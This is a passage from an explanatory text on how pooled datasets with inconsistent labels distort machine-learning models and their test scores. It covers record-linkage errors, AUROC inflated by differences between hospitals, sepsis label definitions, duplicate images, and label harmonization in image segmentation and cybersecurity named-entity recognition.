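Nock and colleagues also ran experiments on 15 public datasets. They split each dataset's columns between two imaginary organizations that shared one to five columns, and corrupted one organization's copy of the shared columns. They then linked the rows by similarity and trained a classifier on the result. They also tried linking only within classes, so that a positive row could match only another positive row. The table shows the results for four datasets with 10% of the shared values corrupted.

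| Dataset | Rows matched to the wrong class | Test error, perfect links | Test error, ordinary linkage | Test error, linkage within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | almost none | 21.1% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| Banknote | 13% | 2.8% | 14.9% | 11.9% |
| Firmteacher | 20% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 12.9% |
| Phishing (shared columns barely related to the class) | 24% | 7.9% | 11.1% | 8.0% |

(The share matched to the wrong class is an average for ordinary linkage.)

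On firmteacher and phishing, preventing matches between records from different classes removed nearly all of the damage, as the theory suggests. On banknote, however, much of the damage came from incorrect matches within classes. On several other datasets, flawed linkage did no worse than perfect linkage, and sometimes slightly better. The largest improvement was on a credit card dataset, where error fell from 41.9% to 23.26%, but that exact figure appears under so many conditions that the classifier may have been predicting the same class for everyone.

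The immunity result also held, but the margin it required varied by dataset. On a dataset of white wines, where the largest margin was about 3, the flawed classifier made no mistakes on cases with a margin above about 0.5. On the credit card data, where the largest margin was 188, the margin had to exceed about 100.

Linking within classes requires both organizations to have labels, although Nock and colleagues got some improvement by guessing one side's labels from the other's. New customers have no labels yet, so the method can only reduce linking errors in the training data. Robach and colleagues warn, in the context of treatment effects, that using the variables under study to link records favors pairs that fit the expected relationship. Linking within classes may likewise make the insurer's columns look more informative than they will be for new customers.

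### Missed matches become negative labels

Developers often take labels from a register. For example, they may label patients with a linked entry in the death register as dead and all others as survivors. Each missed match then produces a false negative label. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* warns that missed matches lead to undercounting whenever a link itself indicates a condition.

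The undercount matters more when it differs between groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have a true event rate of 20%, and linkage finds 95% of the events in the first group and 80% in the second. The data contain 190 events for the first group and 160 for the second, or 19% and 16%. A model trained on these labels learns that the second group's risk is about a sixth lower, although the true rates are equal. This can happen even without a column for the group if other inputs, such as the postcode, reveal which group a patient belongs to.

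As with the sepsis billing codes, the undercount also lowers individual predictions. If two patients each have a true risk of 50%, the model would predict 47.5% for the one in the first group and 40% for the one in the second.

Removing people without a linked record is an option only if everyone should have one. Bohensky and colleagues point out that a living person can't be distinguished from a dead one whose death record the linkage missed. Missed links are easier to identify for births, because everyone should have a birth record. *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research* describes the linkage of Brazilian birth records to a cohort of more than 100 million people. The share of birth records linked rose from 39.4% to 80.2% between 2001 and 2015. People with linked records tended to be better educated, urban and White. Dropping people without linked records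 avoids false negative labels but leaves a model with fewer examples of poorer and rural families.

Missed matches can also create false labels within a single file. If a hospital system fails to link a child's two admissions, the child appears as two children, neither of whom was readmitted. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) tested the English hospital rule in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*. They applied it to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care, for which a carefully checked registry supplied the true identities. The rule missed 4.1% of true matches and made false matches for only 0.2% of the records that had no true match. Together, these errors lowered the measured readmission rate by 3.8%. The researchers expect more errors in ordinary hospital records, where the identifiers are less reliable.

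### Who goes missing

In the intensive care data, the odds of at least one missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black children as for White children, after adjustment for age, hospital and other factors. They were 2.4 times as high for children in the "Other" ethnic group and 1.35 times as high for Asian children. Younger children also had more missed matches, but boys and girls had about the same number. There were few false matches, but they were more common for boys and for the same three ethnic groups. A model that predicts readmission from these data would therefore tend to underestimate the risk for Black children.

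The pattern differs elsewhere. Bohensky and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that compared linked with unlinked records.

| Characteristic | Studies that examined it | Studies that found a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or region | 14 | 13 |
| Income or social position | 11 | 9 |
| Age | 18 | 13 |
| Health | 18 | 13 |
| Ethnic group | 14 | 9 |
| Sex | 10 | 5 |

The groups with lower link rates often varied between studies. Men had lower rates in three studies and women in two. Minority groups had lower rates in seven, but in one Australian study locally born mothers did, because more of them gave birth in private hospitals that lacked their full names. In a US study that relied on Social Security numbers, 21.4% of mothers under 18 had none on record, compared with 3.2% of those aged 25 to 29. Since very young mothers have riskier pregnancies, missed links could hide some of that risk.

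Differences between hospitals and regions were the most consistent finding, and they matter most for pooling. In a system for tracking psychiatric patients in Ontario, about 22% of identifier codes were wrong at community agencies, compared with 0.5% at psychiatric hospitals. If a developer took outcomes from such a system, community patients would appear to have fewer outcomes. A model that can recognize the type of institution could then use it as a source shortcut, even if all patients were equally ill and all staff followed the same labeling convention.

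In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the Fellegi–Sunter method on databases in Indiana. Two people reviewed each of 62,000 pairs of records to establish whether both records belonged to the same person. The method found between 85% and 99% of the true matches in every racial and ethnic group. Accuracy differed more noticeably between databases, and was lower for newborn screening records and the federal death file than for the state's network of hospital and clinic records. In at least one age group, linkage to the death file found only about 70% of the true matches. At that rate, about three in ten deaths would be labeled as survivals in the data used to train a model.

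These tests probably understate the differences between racial groups. Barboi and colleagues assigned a pair to a group only if both records listed the same race, which left out about 29% of the pairs from the hospital and clinic network. Matching performance varied most among pairs with missing or contradictory entries. Barboi and colleagues also fitted the method separately to each group, whereas a program in ordinary use may apply one set of weights to everyone. Only 30 of the hospital and clinic network's pairs were from Native American patients.

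*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* reports on 5.86 million US patients whose health records researchers linked to census data. The two sources disagreed about race or ethnicity for 8.0% of the patients, and more often in the smallest groups. The measured gap in link rates between two groups may therefore depend on which source defines the groups.

### Correcting for linkage errors

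If false matches are random and an analyst knows how common they are, the correction is simple. Dividing the slope of 1.8 by 0.9 gives back 2. But analysts rarely know the rate. Harron and colleagues explain that, to protect privacy, one team often links the records using names and birth dates, and another receives only the linked file without them, so the second team can't check the links. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to estimate the errors or carry the uncertainty into their results. Kamat and Gutman divide these methods into three groups: likelihood and Bayesian methods, imputation, and weighting.

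Imputation treats the true links as missing data. If a patient's record has two possible matches, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the analyst creates many versions of the linked file and uses the first match in about 70% of them. The analyst then fits the model to every version and combines the results. Estimates that vary a lot between versions depend heavily on uncertain links.

Linked records can also contradict each other. In *Posterior Prototyping*, Kaplan, Betancourt and Steorts (2018) give an example of four records that software attributes to one man, with blood pressures of 158, 149, 131 and 131. In their method, also called posterior prototyping, a Bayesian linkage model produces many possible groupings of the records. For each grouping, the software picks the record that best represents each person. The share of groupings in which it picks a record becomes that record's weight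 in the regression.

Slawski's 2025 method looks for false matches in the linked file itself. It assumes that the outcome of a correct link follows the regression, while the outcome of a false link is a random draw from everyone's outcomes. Suppose 10% of links are false and outcomes in the whole file average 20, give or take 10. If the regression predicts 20 for a patient, give or take 2, a link with an outcome of 21 has about a 2% chance of being false, while a link with an outcome of 35 is almost certainly false. The software refits the regression, giving less weight to links that are more likely to be false, then recalculates the chances and repeats until the results settle.

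A real patient with an unusual outcome looks just like a false match, so if the regression is wrong for some type of patient, the method may discount the records that would reveal the mistake. Slawski therefore also considers a sample of links that a reviewer has checked by hand. Keeping only the links confirmed as correct is not enough, because linkage succeeds more often for some people than for others. Slawski gives more weight to correct links from people whose links are often wrong and proves that the resulting estimate is unbiased under stated assumptions. One assumption is that the reviewer makes no mistakes, but in the Indiana study the two reviewers disagreed on 3.9% of pairs.

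To estimate treatment effects, Robach and colleagues instead recommend using a strict cutoff to remove most false matches, then correcting for how unrepresentative the remaining people are. For example, an analyst can estimate how outcomes depend on patients' characteristics in the linked sample and then apply the result to everyone in the original file. In their simulation, 400 people were in both files, but strict linkage kept only 110 to 130 pairs, about 3% of them false. The usual estimates of the treatment effect were off by 1.3 to 2.2 points on average, while most of those that modeled outcomes for the whole original file were off by 0.1 to 0.2. Reweighting the linked patients to resemble the original group failed here because the two groups were too different.

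These corrections for selection don't remove the effect of the remaining false matches. Robach and colleagues advise analysts who can't control the false-match share to treat the results with caution or abandon the analysis. Their method estimates one average effect, for which a small bias may be tolerable. A model used to make decisions about individuals also has to be accurate for the common kinds of people whom strict linkage tends to leave out.

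The labels need to be corrected for missed matches. In the two-group example, dividing 19% by 0.95 and 16% by 0.80 gives 20% for both, and the same division corrects each patient's risk. This correction requires each group's link rate and assumes that linkage misses events at random within the group. If linkage misses events more often among the sickest patients, their corrected risk will still be too low.

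*Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* reports that adding a probabilistic step to the rule for linking English hospital records reduced missed matches and made estimates of readmission rates less biased for some patient groups, including ethnic minorities. The paper's reference data also suggest that ethnic group, family doctor and diagnosis codes could improve linkage substantially. Using diagnoses requires care, however, because a model later trained to predict illness from the linked file would learn partly from links that the illness helped to create.

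## What do inconsistent labels do to test scores?

Developers usually test a model by holding back a random part of the pooled data, training on the rest and comparing the model's predictions with the held-back labels. Those labels come from the same sources as the training labels and follow the same conventions, so a model can raise its score by reproducing those conventions, even where they contradict each other.

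In the two-hospital example, suppose hospital B's cut-off of 0.6 is medically correct and hospital A's cut-off of 0.4 is too low. A model that applies 0.6 to everyone makes no medical mistakes, but it scores only 86% on the pooled test. A model that applies A's cut-off scores 94%, and a model that also uses the mark on the images scores 98%.

AUROC has the same problem. Hospital A labels a patient with a severity of 0.45 as positive, and hospital B labels a patient with a severity of 0.55 as negative, so AUROC counts ranking the sicker patient higher as an error. A score equal to severity has an AUROC of 1 within each hospital but 0.98 on the pooled data. Adding 0.2 to the score of every patient at hospital A would raise the pooled AUROC to 1 but make the score a worse measure of severity.

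### Pairs from the same hospital and pairs from different ones

In a pooled test, some of the positive–negative pairs that AUROC compares come from one source and the others from two. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which deals with predicting when AI agents will fail at a task, gives the formula:

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within sources + (1 − w) × AUROC between sources,

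w = Σ P_s N_s / (Σ P_s × Σ N_s), summed over the sources s.

P_s and N_s are the numbers of positive and negative cases at source s, so w is the share of pairs whose two cases come from the same source. The within-source AUROC is an average across sources, weighted by each source's number of pairs.

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 test patients. The positive rate is 40% at the first and 10% at the second. Suppose also that a model gives every patient at the first hospital a score of 1 and every patient at the second a score of 0, regardless of condition.

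| Positive patient from | Negative patient from | Share of all pairs | Credit for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | First hospital | 32% | half (tied scores) |
| Second hospital | Second hospital | 12% | half (tied scores) |
| First hospital | Second hospital | 48% | full |
| Second hospital | First hospital | 8% | none |

Within each hospital, the AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. The pooled AUROC is 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.48 = 0.70, which many readers would take for moderate skill.

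A worse model can therefore score higher than a better one on the pooled test. Suppose one model has an AUROC of 0.75 both within each hospital and between them, so its pooled AUROC is also 0.75. Another has an AUROC of 0.70 within each hospital but ranks everyone at the first hospital above everyone at the second. Its pooled AUROC is 0.44 × 0.70 + 0.48, or about 0.79. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would choose the second model, even though it is less useful at both hospitals.

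The Mount Sinai and NIH chest X-rays are an extreme case because their pneumonia rates differed so much. By Zech and colleagues' published counts, only about a quarter of the pairs come from the same hospital. Their pooled model's AUROC of 0.931 therefore implies an AUROC of about 0.98 on pairs from different hospitals, far above its AUROC within either hospital. The gap between overall and within-study AUROC in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* arises in the same way.

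A model can score higher on combined test sets even if it trained on images from only one hospital. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on Mount Sinai images alone scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, but 0.862 on the two test sets combined. It could not have learned the NIH's label rate, but it only had to give Mount Sinai's images higher scores overall, perhaps because those patients were sicker.

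Pooling data from departments within one health system can have the same effect. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated a widely used commercial model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Under the CDC's definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.85 overall, but 0.69 for patients admitted through the emergency department, 0.67 for those admitted directly and 0.60 for those admitted after an operation. About two-thirds of the visits were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 6 of those 135,163 met the definition. Most of the pairs behind the overall AUROC therefore compared a septic patient who had been admitted with someone who was not admitted. That comparison may matter when patients arrive at the emergency department, but the lower figures are more useful to a doctor on a ward.

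Pooling can also make a good model look bad. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that inconsistent rankings between groups can lower the overall AUC even when the model does well in every group. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example, restated here with hospitals. Half the patients are positive at each of three hospitals. One score separates positive from negative patients perfectly at every hospital, but it ranks everyone at the third hospital above everyone at the second, and everyone at the second above everyone at the first. Another score has an AUROC of 0.708 everywhere. The first score has the higher AUROC at each hospital and on any mix of two hospitals, but on an equal mix of all three its AUROC is only 0.667,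 lower than the second score's.

To see whether such reversals occur with real scores, Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong, using 11,019 answers to four sets of questions. In 66 comparisons between two methods, one was better on all four sets but worse on some mixture of them. The researchers searched every possible mixture, so the count doesn't show how often a realistic mixture would cause a reversal. All 66 reversals disappeared when they adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution in every set.

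Which AUROC is appropriate depends on who will be ranked against whom. Movahhedrad and colleagues recommend averaging the within-group AUROCs when people will use the rankings only inside each group, and using the pooled AUROC when one score will rank cases across groups. The within-group average suits a hospital choosing which of its own patients to see first. The pooled AUROC suits a national program that sends the highest-scoring patients from every hospital to a single clinic, but only if labels mean the same thing at every hospital. Otherwise, it partly measures how well the model reproduces the differences between labeling conventions.

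### One hospital, three readings of sepsis

Changing the definition of a label can change a model's score more than changing the model. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* tested this with intensive care records from a single hospital, comparing three readings of when sepsis begins under the Sepsis-3 consensus definition (H1, H2 and H3). H1 puts onset when organ function deteriorates, and H3 gives the earliest onset times.

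For each reading, they trained three models to predict sepsis six hours ahead: a set of decision trees (LGBM), a neural network for sequences (LSTM) and a traditional survival model (Cox). They then tested each model against the reading it was trained on.

| Reading of onset | LGBM | LSTM | Cox |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| H2 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| H3 | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

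AUROC differed by 0 to 0.06 between readings and by 0.01 to 0.05 between models. LGBM was the best model under every reading and Cox the worst, but LGBM scored 0.829 under H3 while Cox scored 0.844 under H2. If two teams had published those two results separately, a reader could easily have concluded that Cox was the better model.

Much of the gap came from differences in which patients remained in the data. Models had to predict sepsis before it began, so the researchers left out patients who became septic soon after admission. H3 gives the earliest onset times, so it excluded the most patients. When the researchers applied H3's exclusions to all three readings and retrained the models, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 4.0 to 2.2 points for LGBM, from 6.3 to 1.2 for the LSTM and from 6.4 to 1.5 for Cox. The misleading comparison also disappeared, because Cox under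 H2 now scored 0.795. A label definition can affect a score by changing which patients are included as well as how they are labeled, and readers seldom see the exclusions next to the AUROC.

Changing the time window in which the researchers looked for organ failure affected the number of patients but made little difference to the scores. Counting laboratory cultures other than blood cultures as a sign of suspected infection lowered every score. The test sets were small, with 140 to 317 admissions each.

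The study's models were better at predicting H2's onset times, but this doesn't show that H2 is the best definition, because those times may not be closer to when patients actually became ill. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, similarly treats the definitions as different prediction targets. It found higher average scores for models tested against billing codes than for those tested against Sepsis-3. On that view, a lower AUROC under Sepsis-3 may reflect a harder task.

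Dutta and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the test labels. The commercial model had learned to predict Sepsis-3, but its AUROC was highest on a version of the CMS measure, at 0.94, compared with 0.89 on Sepsis-3 and 0.85 on the CDC definition. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends heavily on how many flagged patients are truly positive, was instead highest for Sepsis-3, at 0.24, followed by 0.16 for the CMS measure and 0.11 for the CDC definition. This metric also tends to rise with the share of positive cases, and Sepsis-3 labeled the most visits septic.

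Timing may explain part of the AUROC differences, because the researchers used the model's scores from before each definition's onset time. The median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival under the CDC definition and 5.8 hours under the CMS measure, so the model often had less information about patients who met the CDC definition.

### Testing on a hospital the model has not seen

A common safeguard is to test a model on data from a source it wasn't trained on. Cohen and colleagues did this for chest X-rays by training models on one dataset at a time and testing them on the others. Models transferred best for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. They did worst on "infiltration", a loose term for something abnormal in the lung tissue. Cohen and colleagues describe the "infiltration" results as inverted between the NIH data and PadChest, which would mean a model trained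 on one dataset tended to score the other's positive images lower than its negative ones. Rafferty and Rajan later left "infiltration" out of their tests because they considered it too ambiguous.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a model on all the datasets together, and it beat almost every other model on almost every test. To find out why, they compared three models on each dataset: one trained only on that dataset, one trained on all the others and one trained on everything. They concluded that the model trained on everything did better because its training data included images from the source it was tested on, and that its score did not show how it would perform at a new hospital. The advantage could come from learning what that source's images look like or how that source labels them.

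Two models can also score well on the same test while disagreeing about the patients. Cohen and colleagues measured agreement between models with kappa and found that copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting point had kappas of 0.75 to 0.86, about the most one could expect from different models. Models trained on most of the datasets largely agreed about enlarged hearts, but the NIH model did not, even though it generally scored well. A good AUROC at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the same concept as that hospital's radiologists.

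A drop in the score is equally hard to interpret. Suppose a model has learned hospital A's cut-off of 0.4 perfectly and scores 100% there. At hospital B it scores 80%, because B uses a higher cut-off and a fifth of its patients fall between the two, so B labels them negative. The model would also score 80% if B used 0.4 but had an older scanner that blurred the images, causing the model to misjudge a fifth of the patients. In the first case the model may be giving the medically correct answers, while in the second it is making real errors. The scores are the same because the test compares the model's predictions only with B's labels, not with the patients' true state or the labels A would have given them.

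The type of score that falls can help narrow down the cause. If hospitals A and B differ only in their cut-offs, a model whose scores rise steadily with severity still ranks B's patients perfectly, so its AUROC at B stays at 1. A large fall in AUROC therefore suggests something more than a difference in cut-offs. It could still come from a difference in categories, as when one source's "pneumonia" is another's "lung opacity". Telling these explanations apart requires relabeling some of B's cases under A's convention or establishing the patients' true state.

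Label differences alone can cause a large drop in test scores. In Bertram and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on the new team's labels did much worse when tested on the original team's labels for the same images. Scores can also rise on data from a new source. Zech and colleagues note that a model trained on roughly labeled images might do better on an outside set that a physician has limited to clear examples. That rise would be little evidence of how well the model handles ordinary patients.

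Rafferty and Rajan's tests suggest that labeling software does not fully explain why scores fall on other datasets. They trained seven types of network on each of four X-ray datasets to recognize six findings. The networks had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.94 on the datasets they were trained on, but many of their AUROCs on the other datasets were close to 0.5. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on CheXpert, although the same program had labeled both datasets. Networks trained on the NIH images scored 0.72 to 0.90 on PadChest, which was labeled from Spanish reports by a different method.

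Some of these figures are so low that differences in labeling seem unlikely to explain them. The six findings included fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, both of which had transferred well in the study by Cohen and colleagues. How Rafferty and Rajan prepared or selected the images may have contributed to the low scores. They conclude that the drop depended more on the pair of datasets than on the type of network. There were exceptions, such as going from CheXpert to PadChest, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 depending on the network.

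An average score at the new hospital can also hide failures. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes an MIT study, led by Olawale Salaudeen, that trained thousands of models in one setting and tested them in another. The models that were best on average in the first setting could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the cases in the second. Salaudeen's method searches for cases where the usual ranking of models does not hold, so these percentages show how large such a group can be. The patients in it may have nothing obvious in common.

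In the X-ray experiments, models that improved on average did worse on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that includes the heart. Cohen and colleagues mention that software and a radiologist agreed least on this label in a check of MIMIC-CXR, with an F1 of 0.462. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be errors in the test labels.

### The same case in two datasets

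Merging datasets can put copies of one case in both the training and the test data. For example, the Kaggle images are relabeled NIH images, and Cohen and colleagues traced them to their originals by comparing pixels. A developer who pools the two datasets and splits them at random can easily train on an image and then test on its copy.

When test images also appear in the training data, a model can score higher by memorizing their labels, but it can score lower if the two datasets label them differently. Suppose 17% of the test images have a copy in the training data, and the model is right about 80% of new images and remembers the training label of every copy. If the labels always match, it scores 83%. If the two datasets label 30% of the copied images differently, it scores 78%, below the 80% it scores on new images.

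*From benchmark to user*, an audit of a model that looks for oral disease in photographs, tested whether duplicate images affected the model's score. Of 1,500 test images, 259 had a near-duplicate in the training data, and more than half of these matched only after the auditors flipped or rotated an image. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.771 on the whole test set, 0.772 without the duplicates, and 0.660 on the duplicates alone. The duplicates contained more labeled objects on average, so they may have been harder, and the model seems not to have memorized them. Duplicates don't seem to have inflated the score on this benchmark, but they could on others.

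Overlap can also spoil a test on outside data. *Analysis of Chest X-ray for COVID-19 Diagnosis as a Use Case* used a public collection called COVIDx and a separate set of hospital images. Some images were in both, because one of the hospitals had already contributed its data to a public collection that COVIDx included. If the researchers had not checked for overlap, they could have tested the model on its own training images and reported the result as an external test.

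*Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images*, a survey, judged it highly likely that some studies of this kind had used the same images more than once, but none of the work it reviewed discussed the problem. The later *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* pooled four public datasets, including the NIH and Kaggle images, and removed duplicates. But some of the data had no patient identifiers, so the study couldn't guarantee that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. The NIH's 112,120 images come from only 30,805 patients, so the same patient can appear in both even if no image is repeated.

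### How high a score can go

Contradictory test labels limit the score that any model can reach. If two sources with the same mix of patients disagree on a share d of cases, and the smaller source supplies a share m of the test set, a model that can't identify the source has an accuracy of at most

1 − d × m.

In the two-hospital example, the ceiling is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 94%, and only the model that used the mark exceeded it. A score above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign that a model recognizes the source, but developers rarely know d because few cases have labels from both sources.

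Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst distinguish the limit set by contradictory test labels from two others, which arise when a model can't learn the task or when its training data doesn't cover the cases it will be used on. Better models and more data can raise those two limits, but not the one set by the labels. They recommend cleaner test data and labels from several people for the same image, so that developers can estimate this limit. The best models had already reached the estimated limit on the LVIS photographs, so further gains there might come from imitating the annotators' habits.

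Random errors in test labels also make models look more alike. By the formula for random label errors, if 30% of the test labels were flipped, two models whose true accuracies differ by 5 percentage points would appear to differ by only 2.

The ceiling on scores can differ between hospitals, so comparing a model's scores across them is risky. Suppose a model flags every sepsis patient and nobody else, and hospitals never bill for sepsis by mistake. Tested against billing claims, the model has perfect recall, but its precision equals the share of sepsis patients that the claims capture. In Rhee and colleagues' comparison, that share was 30% at the median hospital and 54% at the highest, which would give the model an F1 of 0.46 at the first and 0.70 at the second.

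## Does translating labels to a common scheme repair the damage?

Label harmonization is meant to reduce the distortion that inconsistent labels cause in training and testing. It maps or relabels several sources' labels to one common scheme before the data are pooled. This has helped models in some studies and hurt them in others. The result seems to depend partly on whether anyone examined the cases behind the labels or only the labels' names and definitions.

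### The operations and what they cost

| Operation | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | "On Rails" and "train" become one class | Nothing if both labels cover the same cases; otherwise it hides the difference |
| Merge | "Pothole", "bike lane" and "crosswalk" become "road" | The finer distinction |
| Split | "Person" becomes "bicyclist", "motorcyclist", "other rider" or "person" | Labor, because someone has to look at every case |
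| Drop | A finding that only one hospital labels leaves the scheme | The finding, and sometimes the cases |
| Relabel | One team labels every case again under a single rule | Labor, and anything the original labelers knew that the new ones can't see |

A program can merge fine labels into coarser ones without seeing the cases, because the finer label determines the coarser one. It can't split a coarse label, because the label doesn't contain the missing detail, so a Lung-RADS category can't be converted to the NLST trial's label. If both hospitals had stored measurements of the long and short axes of every nodule, though, a program could apply either rule to both sets of records.

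Without measurements, someone has to reread some of the cases. In the two-hospital example, A's cut-off is 0.4 and B's is 0.6. To convert A's labels to B's rule, a radiologist needs to reread only A's positives, since anything A calls negative is also negative at B. If A supplies 70 of every 100 pooled cases, that means rereading 42 cases and changing 14 labels. Converting B's labels to A's rule means rereading B's 18 negatives and changing 6. Converting to the larger hospital's rule therefore requires less rereading, whichever cut-off is medically better. Rereading only the positives or only the negatives works only when the two rules rank patients in the same order, which the rules for "pneumonia" and "lung opacity" may not do.

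Merging labels can also remove a disagreement. Radiologists who can't agree on whether a spot is a nodule, a mass or a lesion might agree that there is a spot. But a model trained on the merged label can't distinguish a 5 mm nodule from a large mass.

### Street scenes and living rooms

In *MSeg*, Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied these operations to seven image datasets that cover everyday objects, indoor rooms and driving in several countries. In these datasets, people have outlined each object or area and given it a class, and a model has to assign a class to every pixel. Merging only the classes with synonymous names across the seven datasets produced 316 classes, with many inconsistencies between them.

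The researchers inspected images to compare each class with its closest counterparts in the other datasets. If two classes meant the same thing, they combined them under one name. If one class contained another, they tried to split the broader one when an annotator could do so by choosing a finer class for each existing outline. If splitting required new outlines, they merged the classes instead, so one dataset's "flower", "tree" and "palm" went into another's "vegetation". If two classes overlapped but neither contained the other, they marked the outlines as unlabeled. The final scheme had 194 classes.

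The researchers split 31 classes, and paid online workers reclassified 221,323 outlines to match. Five workers labeled each batch, and at least a tenth of the tasks had known answers. The researchers sent a batch out again until the workers got all the tasks with known answers right, then took the majority vote. The work took more than 1.34 years of combined annotator time.

Lambert and colleagues then tested models on six other datasets that had supplied no training images. The score for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to it, divided by the number that either assigned to it. The table gives averages over classes, out of 100, for three of the test sets, and a harmonic mean over all six.

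| Training data | Everyday objects (VOC) | Driving in the UK (CamVid) | Indoors (ScanNet) | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single dataset (COCO) | 73.4 | 58.7 | 33.4 | 45.8 |
| All seven, original classes | 17.8 | 56.3 | 45.6 | 33.1 |
| All seven, 194 classes, no relabeling | 70.2 | 82.0 | 43.2 | 57.6 |
| All seven, 194 classes, with relabeling | 70.7 | 83.3 | 48.2 | 59.2 |

Pooling with the original classes did worse overall than using COCO alone, and the common scheme did much better than either. But some of the gain from 33.1 to 57.6 may come from how the researchers scored the models. The model with the original classes could get credit for a test class only if a training class had exactly the same name. For the common scheme, the researchers matched the 194 classes to the test classes by hand. If a test set had a single class for riders, for instance, they added up the probabilities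 for bicyclists, motorcyclists and other riders. The model with the original classes may therefore have recognized many objects without getting credit for them.

Relabeling the 221,323 outlines added only 1.6 points overall. The gain was largest indoors, at 5 points, which Lambert and colleagues attribute partly to relabeled kitchen counters. On one set of difficult road scenes, the score fell from 62.7 to 62.0. A developer with a small budget would get most of the benefit from a careful scheme and could limit relabeling to the classes that matter for the intended use.

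Harmonization improved the model on the classes the common scheme kept, but the model could not identify the others. A later competition scored models on 65 classes of street scenes from Mapillary, one of the seven datasets. The common scheme had merged away 19 of those classes, such as lane markings, so the model scored zero on each of them. It averaged 34.2 across all 65 classes, compared with 40.4 for the winning entry. On the other 46 classes, it averaged 48.3, compared with 43.5 for the winner.

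### Four cybersecurity datasets

*Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* (Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelsen, 2025) describes a less laborious approach, applied to text. The researchers used four datasets of reports about cyberattacks, in which annotators had marked names and terms using between 5 and 21 types per dataset. They mapped these types to four broad labels (organization, system, vulnerability and malware), using the definitions in the datasets' original papers. They treated terms whose type fit none of the four as ordinary words.

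A model trained on all four datasets did worse on every dataset than models trained on one, though the researchers had expected it to do better. They also trained a model that shared most of its weights across datasets but had a separate output layer for each dataset's original labels, so it needed no mapping to a common scheme. The table shows F1 scores.

| Dataset | Four labels, trained on this dataset | Four labels, trained on all | Original labels, separate model | Original labels, shared model with separate outputs |
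|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNRTI | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| AttackER | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| APTNER | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| CyNER | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The shared model with separate outputs did about as well as separate models, so it avoided the damage but did not consistently benefit from the extra data. The scores in the last two columns can't be compared with those in the first two, because the models predicted different sets of labels.

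Jalocha and colleagues examined the mistakes that a model trained on one dataset made on another. Many arose because the datasets' labels covered different things. AttackER's annotators marked generic phrases such as "the malware", while CyNER's mostly marked only proper names. In CyNER, the code names of hacker groups were labeled malware, while the mapping put AttackER's hacker groups under organization. AttackER's annotators also marked much longer stretches of text. One sentence about a hacker group appeared in two of the datasets. In one, the group's malicious attachments were labeled malware and its spear-phishing a vulnerability, while in the other neither had a label.

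Some labels had no correct mapping. DNRTI's "Tool" covers both named malware and legitimate programs such as Word and PowerShell, so mapping it to "system" mislabels the malware and mapping it to "malware" mislabels the legitimate programs. Separating the two requires rereading the cases.

The mapping also created new errors. Jalocha and colleagues dropped APTNER's label "IDTY", then discovered that it should have gone under organization, which the original paper's description had not made clear. As a result, those organizations appeared in the pooled data as ordinary words. This is the same mistake as filling blank cells in a chest X-ray table with zeros. Lambert and colleagues avoided it by marking dropped outlines as unlabeled, which loses information but doesn't add false negatives.

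The researchers kept their original mapping because they wanted to measure what a practical one achieves, so a better mapping might have narrowed the gap. The single-dataset scores match those of models that learned the detailed labels and had their predictions merged afterwards, while the pooled model learned only the broad labels. If those are the same models, part of the drop may also come from training on coarser labels rather than from conflicts between datasets. Either way, merging after prediction is a sensible default because it keeps the detail and lets a developer correct the mapping without retraining.

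### Giving different things different names

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Boundaries*, took the opposite approach and added distinctions. They wanted a language model that could find any type of name or term a user asked for, and collected 54 English and Chinese datasets to train and test it. Many of the datasets used the same label with different meanings. Some kept places like Times Square separate from political units like Paris, while others labeled both "LOC".

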